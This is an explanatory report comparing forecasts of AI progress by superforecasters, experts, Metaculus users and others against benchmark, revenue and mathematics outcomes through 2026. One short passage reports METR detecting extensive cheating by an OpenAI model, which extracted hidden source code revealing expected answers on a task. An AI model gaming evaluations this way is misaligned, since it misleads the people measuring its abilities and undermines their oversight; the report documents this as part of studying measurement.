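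The superforecasters had started much lower on MATH. In the first stage of the tournament, around July 2022, their 95th percentile forecast for 2024 was 55%. Minerva reached 50% at about the same time, but some of them may not have heard of it or may have run out of time to revise their answers. They raised their forecasts in the final stage. One participant, who had read about Steinhardt's first-year results, wrote, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!" People now propose the same sort of correction for AI timelines. As a group, the superforecasters still gave the eventual MATH result less than a 10% chance.

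### Climate technology and simple trends

Forecasters in the same tournament also overestimated progress on some technologies by large margins. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, which are 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

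The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. People who work on a technology may expect more of it, and in 2022 this happened to make the experts' AI forecasts more accurate. So their better record on AI may not come from a deeper understanding of how AI develops. The climate questions also count against a general rule that forecasters underestimate new technology, because applying it to carbon capture would have made a very inaccurate forecast worse.

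Across all settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

But individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but not that it beat the trend method. The Forecasting Research Institute says the simple methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

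That finding is less useful for AI benchmarks than it sounds. A forecast of no change would have done very badly on MATH, and in 2021 there was almost no trend to extend because few systems had been tested on it. The benchmark's creators had a trend across model sizes, but it suggested slow progress. One reader of Steinhardt's results proposed looking instead at how quickly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That history would have justified a much wider distribution for MATH, although the reader admitted thinking of it only afterwards.

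### Disagreement about the longer run

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks were all close to zero. With 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities, the tournament may not have separated good forecasters from lucky ones well enough to reveal a weak connection. Its results give no support for picking a side in the debate about AI risk based on who did best.

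Four months of discussion, with money on offer for persuading others, didn't materially change either side's view in that debate, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years. Both sides often made similar near-term predictions, so it is hard to tell from near-term questions which side is right.

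Participants did change their minds on at least one question, the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030. The experts began with much higher figures than the superforecasters but lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. Both groups ended between about $100 million and $180 million. Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence in 2023, found this baffling and expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025. If Cotra was right that the forecasts were too low, the discussion made the experts' forecast worse.

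### What four related questions can show

All four AI outcomes in the XPT came sooner or higher than the median forecast. If a forecaster is well calibrated, outcomes should land evenly across the forecast distribution, with half of them in the top half. Probabilities like those in the table should then average about 50% in the long run.

Suppose first that the four questions are independent of one another. If the four probabilities add up to s, and s is no more than 1, the chance that a calibrated forecaster would get a total that low is

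s⁴ / 24

The experts' probabilities add up to 0.985, which gives a chance of about 4%. The superforecasters' add up to 0.389, which gives a chance of about 0.1%. On this assumption, bad luck is a poor explanation for the experts' record and a very poor one for the superforecasters'.

But the four questions are correlated, as the misses on MATH and MMLU were in 2022. In June 2023, for example, GPT-4 held the record on MMLU, and a specially trained version of it held the record on MATH. If the four questions were perfectly correlated, they would amount to a single question, and a calibrated forecaster would see an average as low as the experts' about one time in four and as low as the superforecasters' about one time in ten.

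The truth lies between these extremes. The Olympiad result is probably the most independent of the four, since it came later and required long written proofs, but it also depended on progress in mathematical reasoning. The experts' record is therefore weak evidence of a bias. The superforecasters' record is stronger evidence, and other results support it. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU in two successive years, and Todd found superforecasters among the furthest behind again in 2025 and 2026. However, Hypermind's questions used two of the same benchmarks as the XPT, and some of the same people took part, so its results are only partly new evidence.

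Even a tournament with 20 language benchmarks could firmly establish that superforecasters underestimated language models between 2022 and 2024, but reveal little about whether they underestimate robotics, or how long companies take to put AI to use. Results on Steinhardt's two vision benchmarks, a small sample of other kinds of progress, were close to the forecasts, with one slightly above and one slightly below.

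The XPT's next questions resolve in 2030 and cover more than test scores. They include the share of US output that comes from software and information services, the proportion of people in rich countries who are in the labour force, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave the last of these a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, although *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060.

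## Metaculus forecasts of AI progress

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast answers to questions about science, technology and politics, and it tracks each person's accuracy. Its users have forecast AI benchmark scores, the number of papers about AI, computer chip prices and technology companies' share prices. This range makes the site a useful check on Steinhardt's contest and the XPT, where most of the evidence for underestimates comes from benchmark scores. In the site's main AI tournament, users underestimated the pace of change on benchmarks and overestimated it on most other questions, with no clear bias overall.

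### How the site combines forecasts

Metaculus is not a betting market. Users state probabilities directly and can change them until a question closes. Metaculus combines these into a community forecast, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The site keeps only the latest forecast from each person, numbers them from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest, and gives each a weight proportional to

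e^√n

With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast has about 8,000 times as much weight as the oldest, and the 50 oldest together have less than 4% of the weight. If 13 of them revise their forecasts to the same value, those forecasts have just over half the weight, so the median moves to that value.

Metaculus weights forecasts by their order, not their age. If nobody has forecast on a question for two years, the most recent forecast still counts the most. The community forecast can therefore lag behind the news about AI, and someone who later compares it with the result may mistake a lack of updates for a belief that progress would be slow. This is most likely on questions that stay open for many years, such as those about general AI or the Riemann hypothesis.

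To reduce the problem, Metaculus now withdraws a forecast automatically unless the user confirms it, by default after 10% of the question's lifetime. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) found that the site's AI questions were due to stay open for 22.9 years on average, though a few very distant closing dates may account for much of that. Ten percent of 22.9 years is about 2.3 years, and the record on MATH rose from 7% to 70% in less time than that.

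Withdrawals can also move the community forecast even when nobody has changed their mind. In Metaculus's example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. If the person who forecast 60% withdraws, the median falls to 50%.

### The AI Progress Tournament

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed forecasts that Open Philanthropy had commissioned, with prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Stale forecasts were not much of a problem, because each question was open only briefly and closed between four months and two years before its answer was due. For example, in Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art object detection performance on COCO be* (2021), 31 people forecast the best score in February 2023 on a test of finding objects in pictures. Forecasting was open for two months in early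 2021. The community forecast was 62.8, and the result was 65.4.

Prieto scored the "Metaculus Prediction", not the community forecast. The Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to people with good forecasting records and made the combined forecast more confident. Metaculus retired it in November 2024.

To measure the direction of the errors, Prieto calculated each result's percentile in the forecast distribution. A high percentile meant faster progress than expected, so Prieto reversed the scale for tests where a lower score is better. Across all 69 questions, the percentiles showed no statistically significant departure from the even spread that unbiased, well-calibrated forecasts would produce.

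The kinds of question differed greatly, however. The table summarises the results, which Prieto published question by question.

| Kind of question | Questions settled | Result faster or higher than the median forecast | Average percentile of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 20 | 63 |
| Computing power and chip prices | 10 | 2 | 24 |
| Number of papers published | 17 | 2 | 23 |
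| Economic indicators | 10 | 3 | 37 |
| All | 69 | 27 | 44 |

The overestimates of the economic indicators were smaller than those of computing power and papers, and with only ten questions they could easily be due to chance.

These results are consistent with AI improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Prieto suggested this interpretation but also gave reasons to doubt it. Several computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers published in six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

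The individual results give more reasons for doubt. Both of the computing questions that resolved above the median were about the United States' share of supercomputer power, which is almost no evidence about AI progress. The worst computing forecasts were about graphics chip performance per dollar. Forecasters expected about 69 points per dollar in January 2022, but the actual figure was 23, because shortages after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners had pushed prices up. Someone could have made that mistake and still been exactly right about AI. The questions on the largest AI training run are more relevant. The forecast of its computing power for February 2023 was 1.8 times the actual amount, so forecasters expected developers to scale up faster than they did.

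### What the benchmark errors looked like

The underestimates on benchmarks were mostly small. In early 2021, forecasters expected a top score of 57.4 on the object-detection test by that June, and put half of their probability between 57.3 and 57.6. About a month after forecasting closed, a new paper beat the record, and the result was 58.7. The error was 1.3 points, but the forecast was so narrow that the result fell at its 97th percentile. By comparison, Hypermind's forecasters were off by almost 38 points on MATH.

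Many of the tournament's errors therefore look like overconfidence as much as pessimism about AI. Only 10 of the 32 benchmark results fell within the range that held the middle half of the forecast probability, where a calibrated forecaster would expect 16. Another 15 were above the range and 7 were below it. Forecasters seem to have assumed too readily that the current record would stand. The method of combining forecasts may have made the overconfidence worse. A Metaculus researcher observed that the community was already overconfident on the worst of its numerical AI forecasts, and that the adjustment in the Metaculus Prediction added to this.

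The 32 benchmark questions are also not fully independent, because they cover only 13 tests and indexes, most of them at two or three dates. The best score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, was 90.94 on all three of its dates. Forecasters had expected slightly less than that for June 2021, slightly more for January 2022 and about a point more for February 2023, so the same unchanged score counts as one underestimate and two overestimates.

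These underestimates came mostly from questions about images, whereas language models had caused the big surprises in Steinhardt's contest. Progress was faster than the median forecast on 15 of the 19 image questions. On the 11 language questions, it was faster on five, slower on five and matched the forecast on one. The tournament left out MATH and MMLU and used older language tests, and models were close to the maximum score on several of them. Its benchmark result therefore adds evidence about a different part of AI, which is more useful than another test of the same models would have been, but it doesn't confirm that forecasters were underestimating language models in particular.

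### Other studies of the site's record

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, wrote the analysis that Lifland cited in 2022 as a reason for caution. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) used the community forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's lifetime, before the answers had become obvious.

Dillon found the clearest sign of bias in 41 yes-or-no questions about whether a development would happen by a given date. The forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the forecasts had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been about 2.5%. But the questions were probably correlated, which makes the real chance higher, and Dillon called the evidence weak. The questions were also short-range, typically lasting 77 days. In several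 cases AI had not reached a target because nobody seemed to have tried, or had reached it without the journal publication that the rules required.

The forecasts on these 41 questions had a Brier score of 0.2027. Perfectly calibrated forecasters giving the same probabilities would have expected a score of 0.2032, so nothing would have seemed wrong from the score alone.

The tendency to forecast too many events may not be specific to AI. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* reports that Metaculus users tend to overestimate the chance that a question on any subject will be answered "yes", and more so when the answer is further away. If the same tendency produced Dillon's result, that result is a reason to lower the probability of many dated predictions, including some about AI, but it is little evidence of how fast people think AI is moving.

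On the 16 numeric questions, by contrast, eight results pointed to faster progress than forecast and eight to slower. Only two fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, so forecasters were again overconfident in both directions.

Dillon also looked at 41 questions that asked when something would happen. Seven had been settled, six of them earlier than forecast. That count exaggerates how often forecasters underestimated AI progress, because questions that were running late were still open and so were left out. This problem, called censoring, also inflated the number of early arrivals in the scoring of the 2016 survey. To correct for it, Dillon checked how many of the 41 questions forecasters had expected to be settled by then. They had given five at least a 75% chance, and two of those had been settled. This weakly suggests that forecasters overestimated progress, although five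 questions are very few, and commenters thought one of the others should have been settled too. Someone who had written many of the site's AI questions had told Dillon that up to 40 overdue ones would be settled within weeks, but eighteen months later that had not happened.

Later studies mainly measured accuracy. Grilo reported a Brier score of 0.237 for the community's AI forecasts, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, and much worse than the site's 0.126 across all subjects. Metaculus replied that this score came from a small subset of its AI questions. Adding three more of the site's AI categories gave a score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions. In a simulation, perfectly calibrated forecasts scored worse than that nearly a quarter of the time, so the poor score may simply mean that AI questions are hard. The forecasts did much better than an uninformed guess on 88 questions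 with numerical answers. None of these results show whether the forecasts tended to predict AI progress that was too slow or too fast.

Hobbhahn (2022), in *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?*, examined a smaller set of 22 questions of the same four kinds as Prieto's and judged the forecasts reasonably accurate and well calibrated. Prieto also checked a smaller set of 34 questions from late 2019 and early 2020, answered by a mixture of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, and found no evidence of bias. The studies share some questions, so their results are not fully independent.

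### How the choice of questions changes the verdict

The same tournament supports quite different conclusions depending on how the questions are combined. Weighting all 69 questions equally puts the average result at the 44th percentile, slightly slower than expected. Weighting the four categories equally lowers it to the 37th. Using only benchmarks raises it to the 63rd, and using only image benchmarks raises it to the 73rd. These averages are all correct, but they give different weights to things that are only loosely connected.

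As in the 2016 survey, the balanced overall result depends on the mixture of questions. Metaculus's broader AI category is even more mixed, with questions about export bans, new laws, company strategy and funding, all of which people can get wrong for reasons unrelated to what AI systems can do. A forecaster deciding whether to expect faster improvement in AI should give the benchmark results more weight than the pooled figure. The pooled figure is still a reason not to assume that everything connected with AI will arrive sooner than people think.

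The split may not last. When a Metaculus researcher asked whether the split was a statistical accident, Prieto was about 80% confident that the site's forecasters really had underestimated benchmarks up to then, but thought they had probably begun to correct for it. A survey of forecasts for 2025 found nearly the reverse. The combined forecast was about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The survey involved different forecasters and different questions, so it does not prove that Metaculus users had learned from their mistakes.

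A 2025 Metaculus contest shows that AI could still greatly surprise people. The site's professional forecasters gave a 0.7% chance to a result that AI forecasting programs went on to achieve in one of its quarterly competitions. The professionals had relied too much on the programs' early rankings of 277th and 299th. AI forecasters answering the same question gave the result an 81% chance, but they had failed to find the current rankings and were simply optimistic about AI. Metaculus reports that the professionals had beaten the best of these programs in every full season.

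## Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026, scored so far

By 2025, the misses on MATH and MMLU had been public for about three years, so forecasters could allow for them. One group of AI enthusiasts forecast most benchmark scores for the end of 2025 fairly well. Experts and superforecasters on a larger panel still greatly underestimated progress on the same kinds of test, while the heads of AI companies tended to expect faster progress than occurred.

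### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes a monthly AI newsletter, invited people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 responded. Epoch AI analysed the answers and found that most respondents were early in their careers. 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, whereas the combined forecast in Grace's 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

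The table shows their median forecasts for five benchmarks. The scores in brackets include results from o3, an OpenAI model. The organisers updated the survey's starting figures several weeks after it opened, so some people saw the lower scores when they answered.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
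| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

Respondents were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The errors on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified were proportionally similar. On OSWorld, respondents expected AI to fail 40% of the tasks, and it failed 27%. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected 12%, and it failed 19%. The only serious miss was on Cybench, where they expected 38%, and it failed 18%.

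The RE-Bench forecast may also have been too low. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got the winning score on five of the benchmark's seven problems. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have beaten it, but no one had run them on the benchmark.

A few dozen respondents gave reasons for their answers. On Cybench, some pointed to the difficulty of the tasks but did not extrapolate the existing trend in scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because skill at hacking invites scrutiny. Respondents who made only this second mistake were wrong about what companies would publish, but could still have been right about the technology.

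Respondents who expected HLMI before 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The largest error was in the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the current rate of sales, scaled up to a full year). The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The organisers had supplied a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the supplied figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure may explain roughly 40% of the shortfall. Faster growth explains the rest. Revenue multiplied by about 4.8 in a year, while many forecasters who gave reasons extrapolated from growth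 of two to three times.

Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. They put 65% on a higher rating for autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI raised all three. Many had doubted that a model could give much help to a person with only basic training in biology. But respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

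### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey its members for three years. LEAP is the standing panel whose median date for AGI was 2050. Its experts are AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters had finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services.

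Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and some of the results below come from Todd's own scoring in October 2026.

| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Best result reported so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd 32%, more than most panellists | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Experts 14%, Todd 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
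| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Longest software tasks AI completes 80% of the time | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |

The forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was the quickest to fail. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert had forecast that score for the end of 2030. The institute had published the XPT results, which included underestimates of progress on MATH and MMLU, three months before the survey closed.

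A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. When the panel answered, the best four models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14% amounts to about two problems, and the 53% that Todd reports amounts to eight. The forecast was about the best score by any system, so a lucky run on this small set can raise the result, while an unlucky run has no effect. Luck could explain a gap of one or two problems, but hardly a gap of six.

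The last row uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Forecasting Research Institute collected these forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That result exceeded the public's median forecast and came close to the other two, with almost eight months of the year left.

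AI progress since then may be hard to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists several other recent models that still had no published time horizon in October.

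All four rows are forecasts of the highest value reached by the end of 2026, so underestimates again show up before overestimates because of censoring. LEAP's members have also forecast hiring at technology companies, company valuations and data centre capacity, in many cases for 2030 or later. Those forecasts could still turn out too high.

### Why Todd's forecasts were too slow

In a March 2025 article, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of repeating company hype. The article included rough figures for what AI would do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. Todd now judges that about three of these were on track and three or four were too slow. Of his formal forecasts for LEAP, three fell or look likely to fall within the stated range. The other two, for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too slow.

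Todd blames two mistakes. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether that would last. Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one.

The same choice between trends could explain the panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon a year later. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. At that rate, 1.5 hours in April 2026 would become roughly 3.4 hours by the end of December, which was the median expert's forecast. Metavert gives a doubling time of 129 days for the period since 2023. At that rate, 1.5 hours would become almost six, which was Todd's forecast. The match doesn't prove that the experts extended the older trend.

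The experts' longer-range forecast implied even slower progress. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. Even if the length of tasks AI can complete doubled only every seven months from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Perhaps some experts doubted that METR could measure such long tasks, or expected progress to slow sharply.

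Todd's other mistake was to expect benchmark scores to rise by a steady number of points. Progress that doubles a score from 2% to 4% would take a score of 10% to about 20%, not 12%. The doubling has to stop as a score approaches 100%, so this mistake matters most for new and difficult benchmarks. Lifland gave a similar explanation in 2022 for the misses on MATH and MMLU, which suggests that careful forecasters kept making this error after others had identified it.

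### A correction that may have overshot

Ajeya Cotra finished third in the AI Digest survey and has written about forecasters' errors since 2023. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that METR's time horizon at 50% success, then about five hours, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised the estimate because recent progress might have been faster. Cotra's 20th to 80th percentile range was 15 to 40 hours.

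Less than two months later, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR had estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous record-holder. Cotra did not take the number literally, because METR had few tasks that long and its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

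In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new and harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the figure would reach about 35 hours by the end of December, which is within Cotra's original range and roughly a third of the revised figure. The comparison is loose, because 27 hours on harder tasks may correspond to more on the old ones, and AI companies have stronger models that they have not released. Still, Cotra's original forecast currently looks more accurate than the revised one.

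The result also depends on the kind of software task. Ryan Greenblatt had expected time horizons on tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. By the time of the Redwood Research article, Greenblatt put the ratio at about 20 and thought it could be well over 100. Cotra similarly thought AI's time horizon had already passed 100 hours on some very precisely specified projects.

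### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

Todd's rule of thumb is that progress the heads of AI companies expected within six months took between six and 18 months. He calls them only a little too optimistic, which is fair if the progress took close to six months but generous if it took 18, three times as long as they forecast.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, gives a harsher assessment. It grades well-known predictions against their deadlines and counts one success among five settled forecasts, the prediction that AI would achieve a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four failures are forecasts for 2025 by company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce. The site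 picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably more extreme than average, and it counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a failure. People can also disagree about what counts as joining the workforce.

*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, has many more predictions to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expressed actual progress as a fraction of the scenario's speed. For example, if AI took 16 months to reach the point the scenario reached in 12, the pace would be 75%. Their overall figure was about 65% in February 2026, which they raised to about 75% in July after more data came in. The August estimate, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, was 70 to 90%.

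These figures depend on how one combines the predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* graded 15 in February, seven of them about computing power. Weighting every prediction equally gave an average of 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category first, which gave 58 to 66%, because they think computing power is a weaker indicator of the pace of AI than other measures. In August they left out the older predictions about benchmarks and computing power and split their estimate of how much AI speeds up software research into two. These changes could account for some of the apparent acceleration since February.

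The largest numerical error in AI 2027 was overestimating how much public attention to AI would grow, judging by one survey. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and its forecasters see no sign of that. The race between American companies has been closer than predicted, with the leader up to two months ahead instead of three to nine.

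A scenario can run too fast even if its authors' timelines were not too early. Todd notes that *AI 2027* described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which came sooner than their median forecast. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, while Lifland's median at the time was 2030.

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. They relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the true figure were 1.3, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, and the five-month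 lead would probably disappear. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the scenario with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At 80% success, the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times what either company had recorded. Naam's figures imply time horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. But 80% is a demanding standard for everyday requests, because no AI system can meet it at any task length if more than a fifth of the requests are impossible or too vague to carry out. Greenblatt estimated that the gap between METR's tasks and internal company work was only a factor of two or three, though at 50% success.

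### Where forecasts still lean too slow

FrontierMath allows the most direct comparison between groups. The AI Digest respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, which was correct. Most LEAP panellists answered later but expected less than 32% even by the end of 2026. Both groups could have read about the earlier errors, but this was not enough to prevent another underestimate.

Revenue forecasts were too low even among people who expected very fast progress. The AI Digest respondents and the superforecasters underestimated revenue, and so did *AI 2027*, which forecast that the leading company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd is the exception, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing at the 2025 rate from $100 billion in July, they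 would reach about $190 billion by then.

Forecasts of AI's other effects on society show no such pattern. The AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* both predicted more public concern than there was. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Most modestly underestimated the share of work tasks done with AI's help, expecting 4% by the end of 2025 when the result was 5.7%.

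Nearly all the benchmark evidence comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR's November tests also included work that needs judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Few people had registered forecasts for work like this, so it is unclear whether forecasters would have underestimated progress on it too.

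In spring 2026, the public's median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks at 80% success was 2037, the latest of any group. Experts gave 2030 and superforecasters 2028, although superforecasters had predicted slower progress than experts on every AI question in the 2022 XPT. A rule that shifts superforecasters' dates earlier by more than experts' to make up for 2022 would therefore correct for a difference that has already reversed, at least on this question.

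## How different groups forecast AI solving a famous mathematics problem

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven unsolved mathematics problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. AI researchers, superforecasters, company leaders and users of prediction sites had all forecast when AI would solve another, and two more were solved in autumn 2026. The groups forecast nearly the same event, but which of them were wrong depends on small differences in wording.

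### The two results

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it does not, because a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can produce a vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. A week earlier, OpenAI had set groups of AI agents to work on all six open Millennium problems. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. AI then took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

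Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, while working with the company's Claude models. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written programs validated the proof.

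### The forecasts

Grace's surveys included the task of solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium Prize problem. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected this to take 27 years, longer than any of the other 38 tasks. The December 2024 forecast, which Todd cites, was 2054, about four years later than the 2023 forecast. Chance could explain the difference, since only about 250 people answered this question in 2023 and probably fewer did in 2024.

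LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025 on whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. The three groups gave similar answers, but the experts disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

Metaculus users forecast several versions of the event. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they expected an answer to the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s as recently as July, and in about 2035 just before the proof appeared. The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was about an AI working without human help. Two other Metaculus questions were *Will another Millennium Prize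 Problem be solved before 2028?*, which allowed a solution by anyone, and *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, which had a deadline of July 2025.

Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous mathematics problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

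| Forecaster and date | What had to happen | Number of forecasters | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | A top lab could solve a problem of this kind within a year | About 250 | 50% by about 2050 | Clear miss |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | Some of the survey's 1,580 | 50% by about 2054 | Clear miss |
| Metaculus, early 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 75 | 0.8% | Correctly low |
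| Metaculus, closed by early 2025 | Anyone solves another one before 2028 | 182 | 58% | Leaned the right way |
| Eric Schmidt, July 2025 | AI makes this kind of breakthrough | 1 | A prediction without a stated probability | Right, but hard to score |
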